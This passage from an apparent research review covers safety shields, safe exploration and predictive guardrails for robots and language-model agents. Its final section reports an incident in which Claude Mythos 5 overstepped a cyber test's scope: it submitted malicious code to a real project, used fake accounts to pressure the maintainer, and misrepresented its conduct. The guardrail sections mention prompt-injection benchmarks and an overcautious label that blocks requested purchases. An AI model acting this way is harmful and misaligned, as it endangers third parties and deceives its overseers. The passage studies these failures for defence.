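Latent shielding was less clearly useful in a second environment, where a car had to stop as close as possible to the edge of a cliff. When the controls rarely stuck, neither the latent-shielded nor the unshielded agent went over the edge in testing, and the unshielded agent received more reward. When the controls stuck half the time, the latent shield reduced falls from 0.54 to 0.18 per episode, although the results varied widely.

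To compare the world models, He and colleagues gave each agent the same starting image and the same sequence of ten moves, then converted its predictions into pictures. The latent-shielded agent's predictions looked best and were accurate for all ten frames. The researchers suggest that predicting violations may have helped its model represent unsafe states accurately, and that the model of the agent with the perfect shield may have had difficulty representing these states because that agent had never entered one.

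If both explanations are right, a safety constraint can improve a world model through the training signal but also harm it by limiting the data it learns from. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers judged the pictures by eye, used only one sequence of actions, and did not test either explanation.

The unshielded agent committed nearly twice as many violations in training as the latent-shielded one, yet its predictions looked worse. If the pictures are representative, a lack of data about danger can't explain this difference, so the violation loss is a more plausible cause. However, the latent-shielded agent also had a shield and was penalized when the shield intervened. Training one agent with the violation loss but no shield, and another with the shield but no violation loss in its world model, would help separate these effects. The second agent would need a separate violation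 predictor for its shield.

### Switching on the shield too early

A latent shield's accuracy depends on the agent's world model, which is poor at the start of training. He et al. describe an extreme case in which the untrained model labels every state as unsafe. The shield then prevents the agent from exploring, so the agent never collects the data that would correct the model. A delivery robot, for example, might wrongly classify every alley as dangerous and never enter one to find out.

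Their solution is a shield introduction schedule, which leaves the shield off until the model has had time to learn. In the grid world, they used no shield for the first 10 episodes, then applied it in every third episode until episode 20, every second episode until episode 30, and every episode after that. They recommend introducing the shield only once the violation loss stops falling quickly. Over the first 100 episodes on the fixed grid, agents with a schedule consistently earned more reward than agents without one. The researchers did not report whether the scheduled agents' models were also more accurate.

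The schedule improves learning by allowing more accidents early in training. That is fine for a simulated grid, but a real delivery robot would need another source of early experience.

A schedule may not always be necessary. Goodall and Belardinelli extended latent shielding to two Atari games and did not need one. Their shield simulated 15 steps ahead and used safety critics, a kind of cost critic, to estimate the danger over the following 15. When it detected a likely violation, it handed control to a recovery policy. The recovery policy may have made early interventions less disruptive than in the grid world, where the shield tried other actions and chose one at random if none looked safe.

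In the game Assault, the shield reduced violations during training from 11,726 to 8,579, and the best score rose from 34,753 to 57,504. In Seaquest, violations fell from 15,697 to 4,889, but the best score also fell, from 11,400 to 7,040. Each agent had only one training run per game, so chance could explain some of these differences.

Too much caution can also keep a trained agent from doing its task. *When World Models Lie* (2026) tested a filter that treats unfamiliar states as unsafe. When conditions no longer matched the world model, this filter had the lowest failure rate, but it intervened so often that a robot arm stalled. The paper's own method uses new observations to estimate how wrong the model is in unfamiliar states. This method moved the arm away from a vase and then let the arm return to its task.

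### Learning about danger takes data from danger

As Latyshev and colleagues noted, an agent needs experience of danger to model it accurately. Careful driving provides little of that experience, as simulator data from *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) show. An expert driving policy had 1,669 collisions in 10 million steps. Thirteen partly trained policies, with random errors added to some of their actions, together had 28,629 collisions in about the same number of steps, 17 times as many. A well-constrained agent would collect data more like the expert's. Qu and colleagues therefore trained their world model on both kinds of driving, and recorded what the expert would have done in every situation the weaker policies encountered.

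Even this data set covered some dangers poorly. Only 2,896 of the 21,287 collisions analysed involved pedestrians. In the last second of replayed crashes, the model almost always predicted a collision, but the predicted time was often too late. A tenth of a second before impact, its timing was right for 90% of collisions with vehicles, compared with at most 61% of those with pedestrians.

The researchers then added 6.5 million steps of driving, including 2.5 million in which pedestrians stepped into the car's path. After retraining, collisions with pedestrians fell from 8.8 to 5.5 per 100 km, and collisions with vehicles fell from 20.6 to 16.0. The car also got stuck more often, in 11.0% of trips, up from 6.6%, so some of the improvement may have come from caution rather than better predictions.

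Models trained mostly on success can be badly overoptimistic. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) tested robot world models on 484 recorded failures that were not in their training data. Models trained on the official data predicted success in 80% of these cases. Training on new examples, made by altering the actions in successful demonstrations and carrying them out to see what happened, reduced that rate to between 30% and 43%.

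The type of failure mattered as well as the number. With equal numbers of failures, altered demonstrations taught a model to separate success from failure much better than failures from a robot policy acting on its own. The gap between the model's scores for successes and failures was 0.124 with altered demonstrations and 0.014 with the policy's own failures. A likely reason is that an altered demonstration shows how a small change in action turns success into failure. This fits the point in *Towards Safe World Models* that a large data set may still contain few outcomes for a given action in a given situation. An agent could have many accidents without learning exactly where the danger begins.

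Training on failures also doesn't replace training on ordinary experience. In *Beyond the Happy Path* (2026), adding simulated attempts in which a gripper closed without securing an object reduced prediction errors for such attempts by 18%. But successful grasps were still the best training data for predicting whether an object would stay in the gripper.

Some evidence suggests that models can predict failures without seeing many. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) reports that a world model fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations still generated realistic failures, such as a robot arm stopping short of its target. This doesn't establish that the model predicts the right failure for a given action, but it shows that a model can generalise beyond the successes used in fine-tuning. The practical benefit of failure data can also be small. In *Learning Visual Feature-Based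 World Models via Residual Latent Action* (2026), adding 8,000 failed attempts to a world model's training data raised the average success rate of a policy trained inside the model from 17.3% to only 18.5%, a difference smaller than the variation in the results.

### Exploring without leaving safety

An agent can reduce the conflict between safety and learning by choosing its experiences carefully. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, designed an agent that looks for situations where its model is uncertain, but only if it can visit them safely. It keeps a set $\mathcal Q$ of world models that are all consistent with the data so far. During exploration, it solves

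$$\max_{\pi,\,f\in\mathcal Q}\ \mathbb E_{\pi,f}\Big[\sum_t \lVert\sigma(s_t,a_t)\rVert\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{f'\in\mathcal Q}J_c(\pi,f')\le d$$

where $\sigma$ measures the uncertainty about the next state, $J_c(\pi,f')$ is the total cost that model $f'$ predicts for policy $\pi$, and $d$ is the cost limit. The agent is optimistic about how much it might learn but pessimistic about harm, because even the most alarming plausible model must predict a cost within the limit.

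Suppose a delivery robot is learning to brake on a wet slope with two metres of clear ground ahead. Its models predict that it needs between 0.5 and 1 metre to stop from walking pace, and between 1 and 4 metres from twice that speed. It tests the lower speed, because even the longest predicted stop fits in the space available. The result rules out some of the models, and the rest might all predict that it can stop within two metres from a slightly higher speed, so it tests that next. It gradually learns how fast it can safely go, without running out of room.

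The researchers prove that an idealised version of ActSafe is very likely to stay within the cost limit in every episode. After enough exploration, it also finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can reach by expanding what it knows to be safe. The proof assumes that the agent starts with at least one safe policy, the dynamics are smooth, and the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable. The agent may never find a better policy that can be reached only through unsafe ones.

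In simulations of a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart, ActSafe explored for ten episodes without violating the safety constraints. A version without pessimism violated them, as did OPAX, an exploration method that ignores safety. In the pendulum task, ActSafe and OPAX both covered the available states well, but only ActSafe stayed inside the safety boundary. The researchers then used each agent's model to plan how to swing the pendulum upright, a goal the agents had not pursued while exploring. ActSafe performed well but earned less reward than the other two.

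This comparison comes close to testing whether a constraint affects a model's accuracy, since the methods explored for the same number of episodes. But the researchers compared rewards rather than prediction errors, so ActSafe's lower reward could reflect a weaker model, more cautious planning or both.

In the ActSafe experiments on robots that learn from camera images, As and colleagues let every agent collect data for 200,000 steps before safety counted, because a neural network with random weights cannot judge what is safe. These steps made up less than 5% of the total data. Afterwards, ActSafe violated the constraint much less than LAMBDA, the earlier model-based agent, and earned only slightly less reward. Like the shield introduction schedule, this warm-up let the agent learn about danger before it had to avoid it.

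Unsafe data alone did not produce a good model. In a harder version of the cart-pole task, an agent that explored with random actions, without regard for safety, failed to learn one. ActSafe performed much better because it sought out situations that its model could not yet predict.

*Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (As, Krause and Sukhija, 2024) presents CERL, an earlier method from the same group that uses pessimism without deliberate exploration. CERL requires each policy to be safe according to the worst of several plausible world models. It was the only method they tested that stayed within the cost limit throughout training. LAMBDA and Constrained Policy Optimization took about 1.5 million steps to come within the limit. CERL finished with slightly less reward than LAMBDA on one of three tasks. The limit allowed a cost of 25 in every 1,000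 steps, so the agent could still learn from some violations.

Another way to start safely is to give the agent a cautious policy in advance. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) takes such a policy from a simulator or existing data and combines it with a learned model that estimates its own uncertainty.

### When a constraint improves the model

A constraint is most likely to improve a world model when better predictions let the agent do more. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that learns a range of possible values for each transition probability and permits only policies that would be safe for every value in those ranges. As more data narrow the ranges, the shield permits more policies, and the agent can earn more reward.

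Suppose an operator sets a robot's shield to allow braking on a slope only if the robot is 95% confident that the chance of skidding is at most 5%. After 20 stops without a skid, the robot can be 95% confident only that the chance is below 14%, so the shield forbids the slope. After 60 such stops, the upper limit falls just below 5%, and the shield allows it. The robot therefore has an incentive to learn more about skidding, because better knowledge gives it access to a new route. It would have no such incentive if an engineer had written the shield's rules by hand, because its own predictions would not change what the shield allows.

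But the shield also prevents the robot from making the 40 additional stops on that slope. The data have to come from a supervised test, a simulator or gentler slopes that provide information about the steeper one. Without such a source, the constraint narrows the model, however useful a better one would be. If the constraint also supplies a training signal, such as the violation loss, the model may get better at recognising danger in the data it already has, but its predictions about situations the data leave out are still guesses.

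Even careful exploration produces uneven knowledge. A robot that explores as ActSafe does could learn precisely how fast it can go before it skids, but it would learn very little about what happens during a skid. If it later hit a patch of ice, it would not know how to steer while sliding because it had avoided skids during training.

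## Language-model agents that forecast consequences before acting

A robot's shield typically predicts positions and speeds, whereas a predictive guardrail for a language-model agent often describes an action's consequences in words. Researchers presented at least five such guardrails in 2026, which further supports claim (b), that safety constraints lead designers to add a world model. It is harder to tell whether these models' predictions make agents safer.

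### One deletion, step by step

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to free up space on a company's server. The agent finds a large folder of old logs and proposes deleting it. Before the command runs, the guardrail receives it along with the current list of files, the agent's recent steps, the manager's request and the company's safety rules.

The guardrail first predicts the next state, in which the folder is gone and the server has 40 gigabytes more free space. It may also predict a later consequence, such as auditors being unable to trace who changed the accounts last year. It then compares these predictions with the rules. One rule forbids destroying records that an audit might need, so the guardrail gives the deletion a high risk score.

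An advisory guardrail would now warn the agent, which could delete the folder anyway, while a binding guardrail would block the command and explain why. The agent might then propose compressing the logs and moving them to an archive. The guardrail has to check this as a new action, because the archive could be full or open to the public. If the guardrail predicts no violation, the command runs.

A reactive guardrail, which looks only at the proposed action and past events, could also stop the deletion if it had a rule against deleting logs. A forecast is most useful when no rule mentions the action and the harm comes later. Even after a correct forecast, the guardrail can misapply a rule or the agent can ignore the warning. The agent may also behave more safely just because something interrupted it.

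### SafePred: a general-purpose model as forecaster

*SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail of this kind for agents that operate a computer. The agent ran on GPT-4o. The forecaster was a separate language model (Qwen3-Max in the main tests) that the researchers prompted but did not train.

In a single response, the forecaster predicts how the screen will change and how the action will affect the rest of the task. It then lists any rules the action would break and suggests an alternative. It predicts long-term effects directly instead of simulating every later step, which tends to accumulate errors. If the risk score is too high, the agent revises both its next action and its overall plan.

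The researchers tested SafePred on two benchmarks, OS-Harm and WASP. Both include prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads. SafePred raised the share of tasks in which the agent followed the safety rules from 87% to 99% on OS-Harm and from 54.8% to 97.6% on WASP. A reactive guardrail that also used Qwen3-Max reached 93% on OS-Harm and 92.9% on WASP, so most of the improvement on WASP was possible without forecasts.

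SafePred also raised the agent's task completion rate, from 22% to 35% on OS-Harm and from 63.1% to 97.6% on WASP. One of SafePred's rules requires every action to help with the user's task, so the guardrail catches useless steps as well as dangerous ones. In one case, it detected that the agent was repeating an action that changed nothing and steered the agent towards a different approach.

There is less evidence on delayed harm. It comes from 44 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks, in which the agent might, for example, write insecure code or store a password in plain text. The agent followed the rules in 41 of these tasks without a guardrail and in all 44 with SafePred. The paper reports a 35% completion rate for these tasks, but that is the rate for all 100. Its other figures imply that the agent completed 11 of the 44 with SafePred and 10 without a guardrail.

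When the researchers removed the long-term forecast, the agent again followed the rules in 41 tasks and completed 10. Rule-following also fell to 41 tasks when they kept the forecast but removed plan revision. Looking further ahead therefore appears to help the agent follow the rules in three more tasks, and this benefit seems to depend on how the agent uses the forecast.

### DreamGuard: a small model trained to predict

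*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small world model specifically for its guardrail. A language model converts text into numbers. A recurrent network then keeps a running summary of what has happened and predicts how the proposed action would change it. DreamGuard uses this predicted state to estimate the immediate danger and the risk accumulated over several steps.

For example, an agent might find an internal file, move it to a workspace folder and then create a public link to it. Only the last step exposes the file, but the first two make the exposure possible. In training, the hazardous step has a risk label of 1, and the steps shortly before it have the label

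$$y_t=\exp\left(-\frac{t_{\text{haz}}-t-1}{\rho}\right)$$

where $t_{\text{haz}}$ is the hazardous step and $\rho$ controls how quickly the label shrinks for earlier steps. If $\rho$ is 2, moving the file has a label of 1 and finding it has a label of 0.61. Steps too far from the hazard have a label of 0, as do all steps in safe runs.

DreamGuard blocks an action if the immediate danger is high, and puts it on hold if the combined evidence is worrying but less direct. The researchers set both thresholds using safe runs to limit false alarms.

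DreamGuard was trained on SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk builds up over many steps. On runs it had not seen, it caught 96.3% of unsafe ones and raised false alarms on 3.7% of safe ones. It usually intervened several steps before the first hazardous action. On three other benchmarks, without further training, it caught between 74% and 77% of unsafe runs, with false alarms on 10% to 29% of safe ones. In a live test with GPT-5.1 as the agent, it had a safety rate of 72.9% and preserved 90.4% of task utility, the best balance of any guardrail tested.

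Each check took about 25 milliseconds. SafePred took 7 to 19 seconds in the same tests and caught only 15% to 38% of unsafe runs. These results do not directly contradict SafePred's own, because Chen and colleagues measured how the agent behaved after receiving feedback, while these tests measured whether the guardrail flagged recorded runs.

The researchers also tested DreamGuard with parts removed. On one benchmark, a version that assessed the current state instead of the predicted one caught almost as many unsafe runs (76.1% compared with 77.2%), but its false-alarm rate rose from 9.8% to 25.4%. Without the initial training on predicting the next observation, DreamGuard caught every unsafe run but also flagged 92% of the safe ones. Prediction therefore helped mainly by letting the guardrail allow more safe actions, much as a shielded robot can use more routes when it knows more about skidding.

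DreamGuard offers little support for claim (c), that training under a constraint makes a given world model more accurate. In the first stage of training, the recurrent core learned how states change. The researchers then added the risk labels but kept this core fixed. The labels could therefore change how the model represented a situation, but not what the core had learned about the effects of actions.

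### Three guardrails based on trained language models

SafeMCP, JANUS and SeerGuard also use models trained specifically to forecast consequences. Each forecaster starts from a language model with about 8 billion parameters, the numbers a neural network learns.

*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) puts the guardrail on the server that supplies the agent's tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to software and data. It predicts the state after each action and removes tools that could cause harm in that state. For example, an agent with administrator access might turn off a firewall to finish a job. If the tool for doing this has been removed, the agent may open only the network ports it needs. SafeMCP can also block individual actions as a second line of defence.

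On ToolEmu, a benchmark of simulated tools, SafeMCP raised the GPT-4o agent's safety score from 0.42 to 0.99 and lowered its utility score from 0.25 to 0.22. It also reduced the estimated cost of a set of runs from \$2.42 to \$1.50, because the agent took fewer steps.

*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trains a guard to write a short summary of what an agent will probably do next and what will happen, then use the summary to judge whether the run is heading for harm. In one example, an agent plans to update a graphics driver to train a model, but the update would break a lighting program that the agent had set up earlier. A guard can detect this danger only if it connects the two tasks.

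*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) protects phone agents, which tap and type on the screen. It trains a forecaster to describe the next screen in words, since a safety decision rarely depends on the exact pixels. It also rejects openly malicious requests before the agent starts. With one agent, a combined score for refusing risky tasks and completing harmless ones rose from 0.191 to 0.596. That score does not show how much of the gain came from the forecasts rather than the initial filter.

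One of SeerGuard's training examples shows that a correct forecast does not guarantee a sound safety judgement. A user asks the agent to buy a white T-shirt, and the agent is about to tap the checkout button. The example correctly predicts that the payment page will open, but labels the action unsafe because it counts as unauthorised spending. A guardrail that learned to apply this label consistently would block purchases that users had requested.

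The guardrails get their forecasts from different sources.

| Guardrail | Forecaster | Training to predict consequences |
|---|---|---|
| SafePred | Separate general-purpose model | None in the main version |
| DreamGuard | Separate small recurrent model | Yes |
| SafeMCP | Separate language model | Yes |
| JANUS | Separate language model | Yes |
| SeerGuard | Separate language model that also reads images | Yes |
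| Main tests in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* | The agent's own model, prompted to look ahead | None |

Prompting a language model to forecast consequences draws on knowledge already in the model. A separate guardrail model may contain knowledge the agent lacks, but only training adds new predictive knowledge. A safety constraint can therefore lead designers to train a richer world model in the guardrail while the agent's own model stays the same.

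### Advisory and binding forecasts

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* is the most detailed test of how forecasts affect behaviour. It covers four agent models in two environments. In HarnessAudit, agents do digital office work under rules about which tools and information they may use. In IS-Bench, they do simulated household chores.

Each agent worked under three conditions: without external forecasts, with advisory forecasts it could choose to request, and with binding forecasts. The table lists the results in that order. Safe success means completing a household task and passing its safety checks.

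| Agent model | Office work: safety adherence | Office work: completion | Chores: task success (%) | Chores: confirmed safe success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 77.6 / 77.6 / 77.6 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 96.2 / 96.8 / 92.6 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 98.7 / 96.6 / 94.2 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 |
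| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 97.5 / 95.0 / 94.0 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 |

In office work, binding forecasts improved safety for all four models, but the effect on task completion varied. GPT-5.6-Terra's safety adherence rose by 5.78 points while its task completion fell by 4.66. GLM-5.3-Flash gained about 10 points in safety and lost about 8 in completion, whereas Gemini-3.7-Flash gained less than 3 points in safety with no loss in completion.

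The household results were less consistent. Binding forecasts raised Gemini's rate of confirmed safe success from 20.38% to 32.98%, but the rates for the other three models fell. Some of these changes may be due to chance. GPT-5.6-Terra never requested an advisory forecast in the household tasks, yet its rate was 5.5 points lower when forecasts were available. Under binding forecasts, only Gemini's gain and GLM's loss exceeded 5.5 points.

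Advisory forecasts did little good, partly because agents often did not request them. In office work, agents requested forecasts in 25% to 47% of tasks. After receiving one, they usually changed their next action, but rarely from an unsafe action to a safe one. Some agents also treated a reassuring forecast as permission. One agent had prepared a compliance report, received a risk score of zero and cited the score as a reason to file. The filing went through, but the benchmark recorded a violation of its access rules.

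Binding forecasts multiplied the average number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes, by 6.31 in office work and by 3.15 in household tasks. The guardrail had to process the history and rules again at each check, and each blocked action led to another proposal and another check.

Forecasts from other models improved safety less than the agent's own. With Qwen3.5-27B as the agent in office work, binding forecasts from Gemini-3.7-Flash raised safety adherence by 2.7 points and those from DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised it by 3.7, compared with 8.3 for Qwen's own forecasts. Task completion fell slightly in all three cases.

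### Predicting several steps ahead

The same researchers tested seven forecasting models on recorded runs. Each model received the record of a run up to a proposed action and predicted whether that action, or a particular later one, would break a safety rule. The tests covered six actions in office work and three in household tasks.

They paid particular attention to recall, the share of risky actions that a model detects. Accuracy can be misleading when most actions are safe, because a model can score well by always answering "safe". The same problem arises with Nayebi's one-sided bets.

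Several models had much lower recall beyond the first action, even though their accuracy stayed fairly stable. They also became worse at identifying which rule the agent would break. Some models recovered at later steps. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate agents' environments, kept comparatively stable recall when it predicted the risk directly.

These results depend on both the forecaster's world model and how well it predicted which actions the agent would choose next. In the server example, the forecaster might predict exactly what deleting the logs would do but fail to predict that the agent would later e-mail them to a supplier.

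### When the forecasts are false

If forecasts make agents safer because of their content, false forecasts should remove the benefit. The researchers tested this in office work by either deleting the explanation from the binding guardrail's feedback, replacing it with irrelevant text or filler, or garbling its key words.

Replacing the real explanation with irrelevant text raised Qwen3.5-27B's safety adherence from 85.1 to 88.6 but lowered its completion from 82.4 to 71.9. Without forecasts, safety adherence was 76.8. For example, an agent that had proposed publishing private data might be told only that the workspace contained several folders and still propose something safer. GLM-5.3-Flash showed a similar pattern when the explanation was missing, irrelevant or garbled. With Gemini-3.7-Flash, the same changes reduced both safety and completion.

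In all four versions, the agent lost the genuine explanation, but the guardrail still used the forecaster's genuine risk judgement to decide which actions to block. Because the agent still benefited from that judgement, the results don't establish that part of the gain comes from making it pause and reconsider, without a better world model.

A fifth version reversed the judgement as well, so the guardrail tended to allow what it should have blocked, and vice versa. In another test, the researchers replaced the forecast with the actual result of running each proposed action in a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment. Each cell below gives safety adherence, then task completion.

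| Feedback | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forecasts | 76.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 69.5 / 88.1 |
| Normal binding forecasts | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| Reversed forecasts | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
| Real outcomes from a sandbox | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

Reversed forecasts produced the highest safety scores, but the agents completed very little and avoided most violations by hardly acting. This result is better evidence that the safety score rewards inaction than that false forecasts are useful.

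A better control would block randomly chosen actions as often as the real guardrail blocks risky ones. If agents became just as safe with this control without completing fewer tasks, interruption alone would explain the gain. Otherwise, the guardrail's risk judgement must have contributed.

In the sandbox, a perfect one-step forecast made almost no further difference to safety for Qwen and GLM. It raised Gemini's safety adherence by about 10 points and slightly increased its completion, so accurate information can greatly help an agent that uses it well.

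A guardrail can correctly predict a danger and still fail to prevent it. In one household task, an agent had to pour water into a mug next to a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip. The simulator did not allow that, so the agent proposed pouring again. The strip was still on, but the guardrail now scored the risk at 0.45, below its threshold of 0.7. The agent poured the water and failed the safety check.

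### Does a better forecaster make an agent safer?

SafePred's results suggest that a better forecaster helps an agent both follow rules and complete tasks. With the two best forecasting models, the agent followed the rules in 98% to 99% of OS-Harm tasks and completed 35% to 38% of them. With three other models that had no special training, it followed the rules in 92% to 94% and completed 19% to 24%. Chen and colleagues explain that weaker models often mistook reasonable exploration for serious risk.

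However, stronger language models are also better at applying rules and giving advice, so these results do not isolate the effect of prediction quality. The evidence from fine-tuning, or further training on a specific task, is weaker still. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, SafePred-8B, on about 1,400 responses from stronger models. With this forecaster, the agent followed the rules in 94% of tasks and completed 23%, no better than with the best of the three models that were not fine-tuned. The training responses also came from OS-Harm, the benchmark used for the test.

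SafeMCP provides somewhat better evidence that training on consequences helps. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, removing the first stage of training lowered its ToolEmu safety score from 0.98 to 0.80 and its utility score from 0.15 to 0.12. That stage taught the model both to predict the next state and to identify unsafe future steps, and either could account for the difference.

The JANUS experiments test the content of the forecast more directly. Across three benchmarks, attacks succeeded 7.2% of the time on average when the guard wrote a forecast before judging. The rate rose to 12.3% without the forecast and fell to 5.2% when the researchers supplied a summary of what actually happened next. The agent completed 68% of harmless tasks with either the guard's own forecast or the true summary, and 56% with neither.

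Removing the forecast may exaggerate its value, because the guard had learned to make judgements with one. The comparison with the true summary avoids this problem, since only the content changes. It suggests that better forecasts help, although Xiong and colleagues trained each version only once. Even with the true summary, attacks succeeded nearly three quarters as often as before, so poor forecasts probably did not cause most of the remaining failures.

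This finding is compatible with the sandbox tests, in which seeing an action's true result made little difference to two of the three agents. The sandbox showed only the immediate result, whereas the true summary in JANUS covered what came later. The guard in JANUS had also been trained to use forecasts, while the sandbox agents had to interpret their feedback without such training.

JANUS's training also shows that the most accurate forecast is not necessarily the most useful one. Half of the forecaster's reward depended on how closely its summary matched the real continuation, and half on whether the summary led to the right safety judgement. When the researchers rewarded only the match, average attack success doubled to 14.5%, and completion of harmless tasks fell from 68% to 35%. When they rewarded only the right judgement, attack success was 12.9% and completion was 39%. As in the work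 by Grimm and colleagues on value equivalence, a forecast has to be right about the details that affect the decision. For example, a summary could describe nearly everything an agent was about to do but omit the e-mail address that made the action dangerous.

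## Frontier models: knowing the harm and holding back

External guardrails such as JANUS supply forecasts that an agent might not make for itself. The strongest language models can often make such forecasts unaided, but an incident in July 2026 suggests that foresight is not enough to keep them from attempting serious harm. It is hard, however, to establish what the model in that incident had foreseen.

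### An attack on a real software project

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tested how well AI models could carry out cyberattacks by having each one try to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. One was Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The testers deliberately allowed internet access and ran the model without its usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

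In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the test and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. An outside developer warned that the code was malicious. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model then passed the problem off as an honest mistake and tried to add the code again. The maintainer never approved it, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that the incident caused no real-world harm.

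An agent that tries to reassure a suspicious reviewer can presumably predict something about how people react, so a general lack of foresight doesn't explain the attack. But the model may have been wrong about whom it would hurt, because it had called its targets "personas", as if they were characters in the test.

### Telling the model that the target is real

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. During a long task, the software around a model periodically summarizes the earlier work, and the model continues from that summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the model was on the real internet.

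The researchers used each edited summary in two ways. In one, the model resumed its task for up to 50 turns, while a simulator generated the results of its actions so that nothing reached the internet. In the other, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

After about four edits, the model answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers kept those edits and added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in only three of 25 samples. The explicit prohibition therefore changed its behaviour far more than information about the victim had, though the experiment doesn't show whether the prohibition would have worked as well without the edits.

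Six of the seven models in this experiment, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The exception was Anthropic's Opus 5.5. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on how the question was worded. Only three models showed a clear gap when the question was simply whether the maintainer was real.

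The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They looked for the models' reasons for holding back in the chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it acts or answers.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main stated reason for not going ahead |
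|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 scored the same, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail. A more capable model with the same attitude might have gone ahead. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that this could partly explain why attempts became more common from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated.

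### What the model knew when it acted

The attack's harmfulness depended on the general fact that malicious code hurts people who run it and the particular fact that this maintainer was real. Mythos 5 presumably knew the first all along, but the researchers supplied the second in their edits. Repeating it took little more than reading comprehension, so the result doesn't establish that the model already had the knowledge and lacked only the restraint.

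Anthropic obtained better evidence in September 2026, when it assessed four other incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository while repeatedly asserting that it was in a simulation. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from that run without the preceding context. The copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than the model had been during the run.

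The same model therefore interpreted the same evidence differently when it had a task to finish. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. Mythos 5 made more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of general ability is not a good explanation.

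If that account is right, the model's picture of its situation was wrong when it acted, and pursuing the task had contributed to the error. Giving such a model more knowledge about the world might only give it more ways to justify its actions.

Alternatively, the model may never have used its knowledge of the harm. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs in which it attacked included any explicit reasoning about real-world harm. A planner like Liu and colleagues' predicts the cost of every plan it considers because its designers wrote that step into the algorithm. Nothing comparable forces a language model to consider harm before each action. Chains of thought are an incomplete record, though, so a model may have taken harm into account without writing about it.

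Some of Anthropic's results suggest that knowing an environment is real can lead a model to hold back. Clearer signs that the environment was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It did stop when Anthropic gave it unambiguous evidence. An internal research model of about the same ability stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real. That may have been luck, since the model usually continued when Anthropic reran the task from earlier points.

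Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was in scope, because it was reachable from the exercise network and shared a name with the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Like the "DO NOT ATTACK" heading, those clues concerned permission rather than consequences. A model can obey a prohibition without predicting any harm, just as a robot can stop whenever somebody is close.

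### Why newer models hold back more often

Anthropic's later models attacked much less often than Mythos 5 in both organisations' tests, but the size of the improvement varied. In UK AISI's 100 challenges, the attack rate was 60% for Mythos 5 and 1% for Opus 5. In Anthropic's imitation of the September case, it was roughly 80% for Mythos 5 and roughly 30% for both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In that test, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated.

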